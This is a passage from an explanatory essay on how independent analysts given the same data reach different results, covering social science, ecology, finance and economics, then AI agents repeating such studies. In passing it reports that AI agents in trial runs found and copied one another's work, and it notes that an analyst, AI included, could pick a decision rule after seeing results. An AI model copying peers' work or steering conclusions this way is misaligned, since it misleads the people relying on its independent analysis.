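Breznau and colleagues attribute the remainder to a "hidden universe" of small decisions that researchers hardly notice making. Such decisions probably explain some of it, but the 95.2% figure depends heavily on the method. With 107 decisions and only 87 cases at team level, the organisers could not fit all the decisions at once, and their preferred model had room for 18 variables. The effect of one choice may also depend on several others. For comparison, the organisers generated 2,304 models by systematically varying the choices by computer. The same method explained only about 16% of the variance in that set, even though a program had made every choice, so none was idiosyncratic. The method can evidently miss most of the effect of known choices. The organisers also searched about a million models that included pairs of interacting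 choices, and these explained no more, although each could include only seven such pairs.

Whatever the true share, a reader would struggle to tell from a methods section which choices moved an estimate. A methods section typically lists the kinds of choices the organisers recorded, but in far less detail. Even with that extra detail and the code, the organisers could not say which choices had pushed a given team's estimate up or down.

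The estimates were also small. Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023), in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, pointed out that in 90% of the estimates, a rise of one standard deviation in immigration went with a change of less than 0.037 standard deviations, in either direction, in support for social policy.

### The nonstandard error

A spread of 0.037 is hard to interpret without a benchmark, and finance researchers proposed using the standard error as one. The standard error's counterpart, the *nonstandard error*, measures how much an estimate varies when different analysts use the same sample.

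The term "nonstandard error" comes from Menkveld and colleagues' *Nonstandard Errors* (2024), in which 164 teams tested six hypotheses about trading in futures on the EURO STOXX 50, an index of large European companies. The paper measured the nonstandard error by the interquartile range, the width of the interval that holds the middle half of the teams' estimates. It was about as large as the standard error of a single team's estimate. Gao and Xiao's *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (2026) describes the original study's design and main results and repeats the experiment with AI agents.

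A short calculation shows what this does to a confidence interval. Let σ be the standard error and ν the standard deviation of estimates across analysts. If the two sources of error are independent, an estimate from a randomly chosen analyst with a random sample has a standard deviation of

√(σ² + ν²)

The interquartile range of a normal distribution is 1.35 standard deviations. If the interquartile range of the analysts' estimates equals σ, then their standard deviation ν is 0.74σ and the combined standard deviation is 1.24σ. A conventional 95% confidence interval extends 1.96σ on either side of the estimate and ignores ν, so it would contain the true value only about 88% of the time. This assumes that the analysts' estimates are normally distributed around the truth. If most analysts share the same bias, the interval will miss more often.

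Most of the spread in the finance study came from how often teams sampled the data (daily or monthly, for instance) and which model they used for the trend. One model averaged the percentage changes from each period to the next, which can show growth even in a series that ends where it began. Suppose a measure of trading goes from 100 to 50 and back to 100. The changes are −50% and +100%, which average to a gain of 25% per period, but a straight line fitted to the same three numbers is flat. Both calculations are correct, yet an analyst using the first would report rapid growth and one using the second would report none. The gap grows as the series becomes more volatile, so the choice of sampling frequency can widen or narrow it.

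After working alone, each finance team received written comments from a pool of 34 peer evaluators. It then saw the five papers the evaluators had rated highest. In the fourth and last stage, it could update its estimates, with no requirement to write new code. The nonstandard error fell by 47% over the four stages. Under the assumptions of the calculation above, that would raise the coverage of a 95% interval from 88% to about 93%.

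It is harder to establish whether the teams also got closer to the truth. Comments can expose a mistake or a poor measure, and estimates then converge because some of them have improved. But teams that see the five top-rated papers may also copy them. If those papers share a flaw, copying makes the estimates more alike but no more accurate. Gao and Xiao suspect imitation among their AI agents, whose estimates converged sharply after the agents saw the top papers but not after they received written criticism.

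The 164 teams spent an estimated 27 person-years on the project, which Gao and Xiao value at about $2.7 million. At that cost, few questions will ever get the same treatment from human analysts.

Analysts can reach different conclusions even when the nonstandard error is small. The school's four combinations of exclusion rule and outcome measure all give estimates between 3 and 4 points. That range is narrow compared with the first analyst's standard error of about 1.7 points, but only one of the four estimates is statistically significant.

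### Can analysis alone vary as much as separate studies do?

Scientists who combine published studies in a meta-analysis usually find that the results vary more than sampling error can explain. They often assume that the extra variation reflects real differences between places, species or populations. That assumption looks much weaker if analysts can produce as much variation from a single dataset.

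For *Same data, different analysts*, Gould, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recruited 174 teams of ecologists and evolutionary biologists to analyse one of two unpublished datasets. One came from an experiment in an English wood, where researchers had moved blue tit chicks between nests to make some broods larger and others smaller. Teams had to find out how far competition with siblings affects growth, using measurements of 3,720 chicks. The other dataset recorded plants in 351 plots on Australian farmland, and the question was how grass cover influences the number of eucalyptus seedlings. Neither question specified which variables to use.

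The online edition of *Same data, different analysts*, which counts slightly fewer usable results than the journal version, reports 131 effects for the blue tits. Of these, 118 were negative, meaning that chicks with more siblings grew less, and 93 of those were significant. Two of the positive effects were significant. Converted to correlations, the effects ran from −0.91 to 0.36 and averaged −0.34. The 79 eucalyptus effects averaged close to zero. Fifteen were significantly negative, 11 were significantly positive and 53 were not significant.

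The variance among the teams' blue tit effects was 0.08 beyond what sampling error would produce in separate studies of this size. Across 31 recent meta-analyses, which combined studies of different data, the median excess variance was 0.105. So analysts' choices on one dataset produced about three-quarters as much excess variance as biologists typically find between studies. Such choices could therefore cause a large part of the variation in the published literature, though this comparison doesn't prove that they cause most of it.

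The variance for eucalyptus was even higher, at 0.27, but this was due to a few extreme results. Three came from analysts who used only 117, 90 and 18 of the 351 plots, and another came from an analyst who averaged away most of the data. Without the two highest and two lowest effects, the variance fell to 0.01. The remaining spread was about what sampling error would have produced if each analyst had collected fresh data, which is close to what the finance study found. Removing the extremes from the blue tit results barely changed their variance, because those effects were spread almost continuously across the range.

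The highest and lowest blue tit effects came from the same analyst, who ran two models with identical explanatory variables, one for the chicks' weight and one for the length of a leg bone. Both models included the number of chicks in the nest just after the experimenters had moved them and the number on day 14, which were highly correlated (0.89). When two variables overlap this much, a model has little information for separating their effects, and a small change in the data can reverse the result. In one model the first count had a strong positive effect and the second a negative one, and in the other model the signs were reversed. The overall spread remained high after all the analyses with this problem were removed.

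The ecology study also tested peer review more thoroughly than the red card study did. About four reviewers saw each analysis without its results, scored it from 0 to 100 and judged whether it was publishable. Neither the scores nor the judgements predicted how far an analysis's result was from the average. But the reviewers barely agreed with each other. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none beyond chance, their agreement was 0.01 for the scores and −0.14 for the judgements about publication.

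That lack of agreement limits what the study can show about quality. If four reviewers give the same analysis unrelated scores, those scores cannot predict anything, even if better analyses do give more accurate results. A safer conclusion is that readers cannot rely on a few expert referees to identify flawed analyses, except perhaps the most extreme ones. When the organisers dropped every analysis that any reviewer had called unpublishable, the variance for eucalyptus fell from 0.27 to 0.01, but the variance for blue tits stayed at 0.08.

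### What recurs across fields

| Field | Teams | Spread of estimates | Split of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cards in football (Silberzahn and colleagues) | 29 | Odds ratios from 0.89 to 2.93 | 20 significant, 9 not |
| Brain imaging (Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues) | 70 | Average correlation between teams' maps from 0.18 to 0.52 | 5.7% to 84.3% yes, depending on the hypothesis |
| Immigration and social policy (Breznau and colleagues) | 73 | 90% of standardised estimates within ±0.037 | 54 reject, 23 support, 12 not testable |
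| Finance (Menkveld and colleagues) | 164 | Interquartile range about equal to the standard error | – |
| Blue tits (Gould and colleagues) | 174 across both datasets | Correlations from −0.91 to 0.36 | 64 negative, 5 mixed, 5 no effect |
| Eucalyptus (Gould and colleagues) | as above | Correlations from almost −1 to 0.37 | 31 no effect, 18 negative, 6 positive, 8 mixed |

The spreads in this table are in different units, so we can't use them to rank the fields. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* (2024), a review of the social sciences, found only three multi-analyst papers that reported every analyst's effect size and standard error in the same units. It excluded the brain-imaging study because the teams gave yes-or-no answers, and the immigration study because each team reported many estimates for one hypothesis.

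In every field, though, teams rarely analysed the data in the same way. No two brain-imaging teams used the same workflow, and no two of the immigration teams' 1,261 models were identical. Different methods did not always lead to conflicting results. Nearly all the blue tit teams found that siblings slow growth, and 59 of 70 imaging teams agreed on the hypothesis with the clearest result. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* (2025), a smaller study of another brain-imaging technique, found that at least 80% of 38 groups agreed on five of seven hypotheses about group averages.

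Whether analysts agree that an effect is significant depends both on how much their results vary and on how far the typical result lies from the significance threshold. Suppose their z-scores have a standard deviation of 0.74, to match the finance study. With that spread, 99.7% of analysts will find a significant effect if their average z-score is 4, about 52% will if it is 2, and about 10% will if it is 1.

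The immigration results don't fit this pattern. If the average effect is zero, z-scores with a standard deviation of 0.74 should make fewer than 1% of estimates significant, but about 42% were, in one direction or the other. That would require a standard deviation of about 2.4. The estimates were tiny, as Mathur and colleagues pointed out, but they differed by much more than the teams' standard errors implied. Some of those standard errors may have been too small. Immigration varies only between countries and years, so thousands of respondents in the same country and year share a single value, and the teams handled this in different ways.

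Expertise and prior opinion did little to predict a team's findings. In the immigration study, knowledge of statistics, knowledge of the topic and beliefs about the hypothesis were not significantly associated with a team's estimates or its verdict, although a later analysis of the same teams disputes this for their views on immigration. In the ecology study, the organisers repeated their calculations using only teams with at least one member who claimed to be highly proficient or expert in the relevant statistics. The variance among blue tit effects went from 0.08 to 0.09, and for eucalyptus it rose from 0.27 to 0.58, because extreme results made up a larger share of those left.

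These comparisons were mostly among experts. Of the immigration researchers, 83% had taught data analysis and 70% had published on the topic or the method. When nearly everyone is competent, differences in competence cannot explain much of the variation in results. Two other findings suggest that experience does help. The fNIRS study's title lists researcher experience among the things that reproducibility varies with. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease* (2025), a multi-analyst study in epidemiology, cites a reanalysis of the red card data in which the teams that their peers had more confidence in got more similar results. Training may mainly prevent gross errors, and still leave experienced analysts with many defensible choices on which they differ.

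## How much of the teams' disagreement comes from legitimate choices?

Teams in a many-analysts study can disagree for reasons other than defensible choices. They may have understood the question differently, one may have made a mistake, or a trivial difference may have put their p-values on opposite sides of 0.05. Critics have argued that causes like these explain most of the disagreement, and that organisers picked datasets bound to produce it. If the critics are right, an analyst who wants a particular answer has less freedom to reach it than the red-card and immigration results suggest.

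### Did the teams answer the same question?

The two sociologists who reanalysed the red-card study in 2021 found at least four different questions in the 29 teams' reports. Some teams wanted the plain difference in red-card rates between dark-skinned and light-skinned players, which requires no control variables. Most wanted to know whether referees discriminate, that is, whether a dark-skinned player gets more red cards than a light-skinned player in the same position who plays the same way. Others looked for the best predictors of red cards and checked whether skin tone was among them. A few deliberately used unorthodox methods, hoping to add something new to the set of analyses.

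These questions need different control variables. Defenders get more red cards than other players, so a team studying discrimination should adjust for position, while a team describing the raw gap should not. A player's goal count may help to predict red cards, but adjusting for it misleads anyone studying discrimination, because a red card reduces the time a player has to score.

The sociologists then settled on discrimination as the question and listed the choices they thought reasonable. A model could leave out each of age, height and weight, or include it as a straight line or a curve. It could leave out position or group it into 5 or 12 categories. It could adjust for club, country or neither, and could include or leave out the share of games won. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 486 specifications. Every one gave an odds ratio above 1, and the median was 1.28, close to the teams'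 1.31. The standard deviation was 0.06, compared with 0.45 among the teams.

That comparison overstates how much the unclear question mattered. Two people wrote the list of options, and they left out some that teams had used, such as adjusting for the individual referee. Their program also made none of the coding mistakes that 29 separate teams can make. A fairer comparison uses the ten teams that the sociologists were sure had studied discrimination. Those teams' odds ratios had a median of 1.33 and a standard deviation of 0.10, which is still less than a quarter of the spread among all the teams. But the sociologists found many of the other reports hard to classify, so the ten teams may have agreed partly because people who state their question clearly also tend to analyse data well.

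Holding the research question fixed did not narrow the split in verdicts. Of the 486 specifications, 68% gave a statistically significant result, compared with 69% of the original teams (20 of 29). An analyst who wanted to report no significant bias could still choose from about 150 specifications, all from a list drawn up by critics of loose research.

All 486 specifications also leave out how many minutes each player spent on the pitch and how often he committed fouls, because the data did not record either. The sociologists calculated that an unrecorded factor could make the effect non-significant if it correlated at 0.1 with skin tone and about 0.05 with red cards. They thought it fairly likely that such factors existed and that better data would show no discrimination.

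A vague question explains why teams disagree, but it doesn't remove the freedom that leads them to different answers. A system asked about red cards can choose how to interpret the question as well as how to analyse the data, and a reviewer would struggle to call either choice a mistake.

### Split verdicts on similar estimates

In the school example with all twenty pupils kept, analysts can compare changes in score, compare final scores, or adjust final scores for earlier ones. All three methods give an estimate of exactly 3 points because the two groups started with the same average. But their p-values range from 0.096 to 0.45, and a one-sided test on the changes gives 0.048. So one analyst can conclude that the course works while others report no good evidence that it does, all from the same estimate.

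Mathur and colleagues argued that the immigration study had exaggerated its teams' disagreement in a similar way. With tens of thousands of survey respondents, even a tiny estimate can be statistically significant, so counting the significant results in each direction makes the teams look further apart than they are. They reported that 90% of the estimates lay within 0.037 standard deviations of zero, but even that narrow range includes sampling error, which confidence intervals already cover. After removing that error with methods from meta-analysis, they estimated that 90% of the underlying effects lay within 0.014 standard deviations of zero. On an IQ test, where the standard deviation is 15 points, that would be about a fifth of a point.

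The second range is probably too narrow, though even the wider one is tiny. The method treats each estimate as if it came from a fresh sample and subtracts the variation that fresh samples would produce. But the immigration teams all used the same surveys, so most of their sampling error was shared and could not make their estimates differ. Subtracting the full amount therefore also removes some of the disagreement that the analysts caused. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* gives the same warning about its own use of this kind of model.

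Three of the organisers, Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke (2023), largely conceded the point in *Reply to Mathur et al*, writing that they and their teams should have paid more attention to effect sizes. Teams with more statistically significant results in the predicted direction were more likely to declare support for the hypothesis (a correlation of 0.55), although the effects were consistently small. Such conclusions often become a publication's headline finding, so readers of the teams' papers would have seen a conflict even though the estimates were nearly the same.

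A rule for how large an effect must be to matter would have prevented much of this disagreement. If the organisers had asked whether a one-standard-deviation rise in immigration lowers support by at least 0.1 standard deviations, at least nine in ten of the estimates would have supported the answer "no". An analyst, whether a person or an AI system, that can choose the rule after seeing the estimate can still choose which answer the estimate supports.

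This criticism applies better to the immigration study than to some others. The blue tit estimates ranged from strongly negative to clearly positive, so they can't be described as the same result.

### Mistakes and data preparation

Organisers can find out where disagreement comes from by removing choices one at a time and seeing whether the teams converge. In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein and Portner, 2025), 146 research teams did the same task three times, with stricter instructions each time. The study offered $2,000 to participants who finished all three rounds.

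Teams had to estimate how much eligibility for DACA, an American programme introduced in 2012, changed the chance of working full-time between 2013 and 2016 among people of Mexican origin born in Mexico. DACA gave some undocumented immigrants who had arrived as children permission to work and protection from deportation for two years at a time. All the teams used the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey.

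- In the first stage, teams received the eligibility rules and made nearly all the other decisions themselves.
- In the second, the organisers defined exactly who belonged in the eligible group and in the comparison group. They told teams to compare how employment changed in the two groups after 2012.
- In the third, the design stayed the same, and the organisers also supplied a dataset that they had already cleaned. Teams were not to clean it further or drop anyone.

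| | Free choice | Shared design | Shared design and clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median estimate (percentage points) | 3.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Interquartile range of estimates | 3.7 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| The same, giving precise estimates more weight | 3.1 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Standard deviation of estimates | 9.5 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| Median standard error | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Interquartile range of sample sizes | 295,187 | 29,144 | 3 |
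| Teams with a significant result | 78% | 60% | 64% |

The weighting follows a 2023 proposal by the two sociologists, who argued that many-analysts studies exaggerate uncertainty by ignoring the standards of meta-analysis, which gives noisy estimates less influence. Here, the weighting narrows the interquartile range by 0.3 to 0.6 points and leaves the pattern across the stages unchanged.

Huntington-Klein and Portner designed the second stage partly to test the sociologists' earlier explanation, that teams disagree because the question is vague. It gave teams a precise design, and the middle half of their estimates spread out slightly. If vagueness were the only cause of disagreement, the estimates should have moved closer together.

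The main reason seems to be that most teams did not follow the instructions exactly. The organisers read the teams' code and found that only 20 to 25% had built the eligible group as specified, although the paper's breakdown by research field adds up to 47 of 145 teams, or 32%. Some departures were small, such as including people who arrived at age 16 when the rule required arrival before their sixteenth birthday. Others reversed part of the rule. The instructions admitted people who had finished high school or served in the armed forces, but a few teams admitted people who had not served, probably because they misread the survey's codes, in which 1 means "not a veteran" and 2 means "veteran".

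The second-stage estimates formed two clusters, one near the typical first-stage result and a higher one near what most teams found in the third stage. The higher cluster came largely from teams that had followed the definition exactly. The second stage is therefore weak evidence against the sociologists, because teams that built different groups were still answering different questions, though now unintentionally. The organisers had also mistakenly left the rule about schooling and military service out of the first stage, so the first two stages covered slightly different people.

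Once the teams all had the same clean data, the weighted interquartile range of their estimates fell 40%, from 4.0 to 2.4 points. Huntington-Klein and Portner conclude that data preparation is a major source of disagreement that reviewers seldom examine. The evidence is only suggestive, because none of their planned tests found a statistically significant fall in the variance of the estimates, and the standard deviation did not fall.

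A few extreme estimates kept the standard deviation high. Even in the third stage, estimates ranged from −81 to +65 percentage points. Permission to work cannot have changed full-time employment by nearly that much, so those teams must have made mistakes or reported a number in the wrong units. The interquartile range ignores the extremes, so it is a better guide to how far ordinary competent teams differ.

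Preparing data also involves legitimate choices. DACA required people to have lived in the United States since June 2007, but the survey records only the year of arrival, so someone who arrived in 2007 may or may not have qualified. In the first stage, 43 teams left such people out of the eligible group and 52 included them, and both decisions are easy to defend. The choice hardly changed the results, with median estimates of 3.0 and 2.9 points. Central data cleaning removed both judgement calls like this and plain mistakes, so we cannot tell from the 40% drop how much was due to each.

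Individual teams did not consistently find large or small effects. The correlation between a team's first and second estimates was only 0.20, and its third estimate was almost unrelated to either. Experience and background did not predict the estimates. The results apparently depended more on the particular decisions in each round than on who made them.

### Were the famous datasets unusual?

A study in which every team agrees is less interesting to publish, so organisers have a reason to choose questions that divide people. They might also choose datasets that allow far more analytic choices than most research does. They could check whether this selection inflates the disagreement by picking published studies at random.

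Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, took 100 studies from a stratified random sample, which draws at random from each of several categories. The studies appeared between 2009 and 2018 in journals covering fields such as economics, psychology, political science and education. The organisers chose one claim from each study and gave the data to at least five independent analysts. The 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses.

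The organisers first asked each analyst to test the claim in whatever way seemed best and reach one conclusion. They then asked for a single statistic that they could compare with a particular result in the original paper. For this second task, they sometimes specified which data to use or whom to exclude, but never the full model.

In the first task, 74% of reanalyses reached the same conclusion as the original study, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found an effect in the opposite direction. All the analysts agreed with the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 claims, and more than half of the analysts agreed with it for 80.

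If every reanalysis had the same 74% chance of agreeing with the original, all five analysts would agree with it about 22% of the time, and a majority would about 88% of the time. The actual figures were 34% and 80%, so unanimous support and the lack of majority support were both more common than equal chances would predict. Analytic fragility is therefore concentrated in some studies, while the conclusions of others hold under almost any reasonable analysis.

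To compare effect sizes, Aczel and colleagues converted the second task's results to *Cohen's d*. For two groups, this is the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores within the groups. It has no units, so researchers can compare an effect on incomes with an effect on reaction times. In the school's data, course pupils gained 3 points more than the others, and individual gains had a standard deviation of about 3.8 points, so d is 0.79. Leaving out the pupil with the broken leg raises it to 1.26.

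Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 of the original d, and 57% came within 0.20. For the school, 0.05 is about a fifth of a point on the test, so missing the narrower target matters little. Missing the wider one matters more, because the median original effect was 0.43 and a drop of 0.20 would nearly halve it.

Some of these gaps come from the conversion. If the school's analyst compares final scores instead of changes, the course still appears to add the same 3 points. But final scores vary much more between pupils, with a standard deviation of 8.6, so d falls from 0.79 to 0.35. Two analysts who agree completely about the number of points would then count as disagreeing, even by the wider standard. Aczel and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion depends on assumptions that may not hold for every analysis. Their 34% and 57% may therefore understate how far analysts agreed in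 the original units. The conversion does not affect the 74%, which is based on conclusions the analysts stated directly.

The reanalyses also found smaller effects. The mean d fell from 0.73 in the original studies to 0.49, and the median from 0.43 to 0.35. The original researchers may have favoured choices that gave large effects, or the new analysts choices that gave small ones, but the averages could fall even if everyone was impartial. The organisers worked from claims that rested on a statistically significant result. When defensible analyses of the same data give a range of effect sizes, the significant ones tend to come from the upper part of that range, so a new analysis will usually find a smaller effect.

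#### Experiments and observational studies

In an experiment, researchers decide who gets the treatment, as the school did with its lottery. In an observational study, they record what happened without intervening, as in the immigration surveys. They then have to rule out other explanations for a difference, usually by choosing control variables, which gives them more decisions to make.

As expected, Aczel and colleagues found closer agreement for experiments, where 44% of reanalyses came within 0.05 of the original effect, than for observational studies, where 28% did. All the analysts backed the original conclusion for nearly half of the experiments and for less than a third of the observational studies. Fields differed less, with 29% to 39% of reanalyses within 0.05 in economics, political science and psychology. Large samples did not bring the reanalyses closer to the original results,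 because a larger sample reduces sampling error without showing which analysis is right.

#### How representative are the hundred studies?

The organisers could not include studies whose data were unavailable. They also dropped studies whose published result had failed an attempt to reproduce it with the original method, and those whose claims were too ambiguous to match to a single test. Each exclusion probably removed some of the more fragile research. The analysts could also read the original paper, which may have drawn them towards its methods. These factors suggest that agreement among published studies in general is lower than 74%.

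Other features of the study could have exaggerated the disagreement. Analysts may have wanted to find something new, and some may have used poor methods. But when other researchers reviewed a subset of the reanalyses, the ones they rated highly were no more likely to support the original claims than the ones they rated as medium quality. Analysts who rated their own expertise higher were also no more likely to agree with the original studies, although most of the volunteers rated themselves highly.

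Five analysts per study are also too few to show how extreme a result someone could get by searching through hundreds of specifications, though they give a reasonable estimate of how often competent people agree.

The results are partial evidence against the objection that the famous datasets were unusual. In the red-card study, 31% of teams found no significant bias, and in the random sample, 26% of reanalyses failed to support the original claim. By that measure, the red-card data look fairly ordinary. The immigration data look unusual, because about 17% of the estimates were significant in the opposite direction from the hypothesis, while only 11 of the 504 reanalyses in the random sample (about 2%) contradicted the original claim outright.

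Publicity for the study blurred this difference. *Same Data, Different Results* (2026), from the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, said that the analysts' conclusions were "completely different" from those of the original researchers, but reported further down that most reanalyses had confirmed the studies' main claims. It also quotes Balázs Aczél as saying that the results do not call the credibility of earlier research into question. That is too generous, since 20 of the 100 claims did not get majority support from their analysts.

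### Is analysis a bigger source of variation than people or experiments?

Results can also change because researchers study different people or design a different experiment. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* compares these sources of variation with variation between analysts, using a measure called the heterogeneity factor:

H = √((σ² + τ²) / σ²)

Here σ is the standard error, and τ is the standard deviation of results beyond what sampling error explains. An H of 1 means there is no extra variation, and an H of 2 means a standard error that included the extra variation would be twice the reported one.

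| What varies | Estimates of H | Median H | Extra variation (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The population, with the same experiment and analysis | 70 | 1.08 | 0.4σ |
| The experimental design, with people from the same population | 11 | 3.36 | 3.2σ |
| The analysis, with the same data | 5 | 4.08 | 4.0σ |

Repeating an experiment on different groups of people changed the results very little, but changing the design or the analysis changed them a lot. Researchers who worry that a finding from one university might not hold at another may have more reason to worry about the design and the analysis.

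The ranking in the table is less certain than it looks. The five figures for analysis come from only three papers. The highest, 12.69, is from the red-card study and falls to 2.72 without two teams whose standard errors were very different from the other teams'. The population figures come mostly from students in Western countries, who may resemble one another more than people in general do. These figures also come from experiments, while the analysis figures come from observational data, where analysts have more decisions to make.

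H also depends on sample size. Suppose analysts' results vary by as much as the standard error, so that τ = σ and H is 1.41. Four times as much data would halve the standard error, and if the analysts disagreed as much as before, H would rise to 2.24. A high H can therefore mean that analysts disagree widely, or that they disagree slightly about a very precise estimate, as the immigration teams did.

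If the finance teams' estimates were normally distributed, their spread would correspond to an H of about 1.24, well below 1.72, the lowest of the five figures for analysis. That calculation uses the interquartile range, which leaves out extreme teams, whereas H includes them. Much of the difference between moderate and enormous disagreement may therefore depend on how a study treats its outliers.

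*Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* suggests that, on a cautious reading, researchers would need to roughly double their standard errors to account for variation across populations, designs and analyses, though it does not recommend a specific multiplier. If the standard error should be twice as large (H = 2), a conventional 95% confidence interval contains the average result across reasonable populations, designs and analyses only about 67% of the time. Suppose 30% of the hypotheses that researchers test are true, and each study has a 90% chance of detecting a true effect. With no extra variation, 88.5% of significant results are correct. With an H of 2, only 49.2% are.

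### The disagreement that remains

The third stage of the DACA study comes closest to isolating legitimate choices. The teams had the same question, the same two groups and almost exactly the same 17,382 rows of data, so they differed mostly in their choice of model, control variables and standard errors. The interquartile range of their estimates was still about 1.5 times the median standard error, and 64% of teams found a significant effect.

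Those remaining choices affected whether a team's result was significant much more than they affected the estimate. In the third stage, the type of model, the use of survey weights and how standard errors were calculated together explained about 34% of the variation in whether results were significant, but only 2% of the variation in the estimates. Across all three stages, teams made 435 submissions with 333 different sets of control variables, but the choice of controls made little difference on average. How a team entered a control, for example age as a linear term or as a separate category for each year, made somewhat more difference.

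Precise questions, clean data and attention to effect sizes can remove much of the disagreement. Competent analysts will still often disagree about whether an effect is significant, but seldom about its direction. Among the randomly chosen studies, reanalyses that failed to support a claim were inconclusive or found no effect about 11 times as often as they found the opposite effect. An answerer trying to dismiss a published finding as unproven can therefore often use an analysis that a competent person might have chosen in good faith. To argue the opposite of the finding, it would usually have to search much harder or find an unusual dataset.

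## Do AI analysts given the same data disagree too?

AI analysts make many-analysts studies easier to run, because an organiser can use a hundred copies of one model instead of a hundred teams. The copies share their training and have no career incentives, so they might all reach the same answer. In 2026 several groups tested this under neutral instructions, and the copies often disagreed, sometimes about the direction of an effect. They also shared habits that led them to avoid analyses people commonly use.

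### One fund, six questions

Gao and Xiao gave 150 AI agents every trade and price quote from 2015 to 2024 for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of American shares. The data had about 7 billion rows. The agents ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with 100 using the model Sonnet 4.6 and 50 using Opus 4.6. Each agent had to decide whether six features of the market had changed, and report an average yearly change for each. A typical agent took 53 minutes and cost $3.17. Gao and Xiao kept the agents in separate containers because, in trial runs without them, agents had found and copied one another's work.

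| Feature | Median change per year | Interquartile range (points) | Most influential choice | Variance it explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.06% | 2.43 | Signed or absolute measure | 17% |
| Quoted spread (gap between best buying and selling prices) | −6.21% | 0.43 | Raw values or logarithms | 88% |
| Realised spread (the part of the gap that dealers keep) | +4.75% | 5.28 | How much weight large trades get | 14% |
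| Trading volume | +5.84% | 10.69 | Dollars or shares | 95% |
| Volatility within the day | +3.08% | 0.54 | Raw values or logarithms | 21% |
| Price impact of trades | −10.31% | 10.34 | Which measure of impact | 62% |

The agents had to determine whether daily trading volume had changed, but their instructions didn't define volume. Ninety agents measured it in dollars and found growth of about 6.1% a year. The other 60 counted shares and found a decline of about 4.6% a year. Both answers are correct, because the fund's price at least doubled over the decade, so fewer shares could trade for more money in total. Agents that used the same measure hardly differed, with an interquartile range of 0.25 percentage points for dollars and 0.11 for shares. The overall median of 5.84% therefore describes only the dollar group.

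For market efficiency, a smaller choice reversed the sign of the median trend. In an efficient market, one price movement should not help predict the next, so the correlation between successive movements should be zero. Suppose this correlation goes from −0.10 to −0.02. An agent that tracks the signed correlation reports a rise, while an agent that tracks its distance from zero reports a fall. Among the agents that used this measure, the median trend was +1.6% a year for the distance from zero and −0.6% for the signed correlation. A strict reviewer might reject the signed version, since a departure from zero in either direction suggests inefficiency. Some of the spread in results may therefore come from choices that are hard to defend.

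Clear definitions helped the agents agree. The instructions defined the quoted spread, and all 150 agents found that it had narrowed. The instructions also defined the realised spread but didn't specify whether to weight trades by size, and the agents' estimates of it varied widely.

The interquartile range was between 0.6 and 15 times the median agent's standard error, and more than 3 times for four of the six hypotheses. For the human finance teams the ratio was about 1. At a ratio of 3, the calculation applied earlier to those teams implies that a 95% confidence interval would contain the true value only about 58% of the time. The comparison doesn't show that AI agents disagree more than people, because the two experiments used different data and mostly different hypotheses.

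### Habits of a model

Sonnet and Opus agents tended to use different methods. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used the correlation between successive price movements, while every Opus agent used a variance ratio, which compares price variation over long and short intervals. For the quoted spread, 86% of Opus agents fitted the trend to logarithms, compared with 10% of Sonnet agents. A researcher who picks a model is therefore also making some of the analytic choices, probably without knowing it.

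The two models' estimates differed significantly on all six hypotheses. Gao and Xiao conclude that much of the variation in estimates comes from differences between models, but their breakdown supports this only for the quoted spread, where the choice of model explains 45% of the variance. For efficiency, realised spread, volume and price impact, it explains 2% to 13%. Sonnet agents, for example, split evenly between dollars and shares, so running copies of one model was enough to reveal that choice.

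All 150 agents estimated change by fitting a straight line over time to either the raw values or their logarithms. In the human finance study, 58% of teams averaged the relative changes from one period to the next, which no agent did.

Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, found the same gap with another developer's model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They ran it 158 times on the hypotheses and data that the 164 human finance teams had analysed. The data were confidential, so the model wrote code from a description of them, and the researchers ran the code on their own computers. In every run whose choices they published in detail, the model fitted a trend line and did not remove or cap outliers, whereas up to 34% of the human teams removed or capped them.

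| Yearly trend in | Middle half: AI | Middle half: human | Middle 80%: AI | Middle 80%: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 4.2 | 6.7 | 7.5 | 27.3 |
| Realised spread | 8.4 | 7.5 | 25.7 | 28.4 |
| Clients' share of volume | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| Clients' realised spread | 5.9 | 5.9 | 16.2 | 27.1 |
| Clients' use of market orders | 4.1 | 0.8 | 120.2 | 2.5 |
| Clients' trading revenue | 4.5 | 21.4 | 11.5 | 248.5 |

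The figures are the widths, in percentage points, of the intervals that hold the middle half and the middle 80% of estimates. Huang and colleagues conclude that AI estimates generally vary less than human ones. The AI interval is narrower for only three of the six hypotheses when it covers the middle half of estimates, but for five when it covers the middle 80%, so the AI runs differed mainly in producing fewer extreme results.

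Some of those extremes were worth avoiding. About a third of the human teams sampled market efficiency daily. Averaging daily relative changes and compounding them over a year can produce absurd figures. Almost no AI run sampled daily and none averaged relative changes, so the model's narrow range of methods avoided a known bias. Huang and colleagues call any departure from the human distribution an "AI error", but acknowledge that this one corrects a human mistake.

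### Reviewers and role models

Gao and Xiao also tested whether feedback would make the agents' estimates converge. Two AI reviewers criticised each report, and the agents then revised their work. The revisions were substantial, with 42% of agents changing a measure, but the spread of estimates stayed almost the same. More estimates moved away from the group's median (36%) than towards it (28%).

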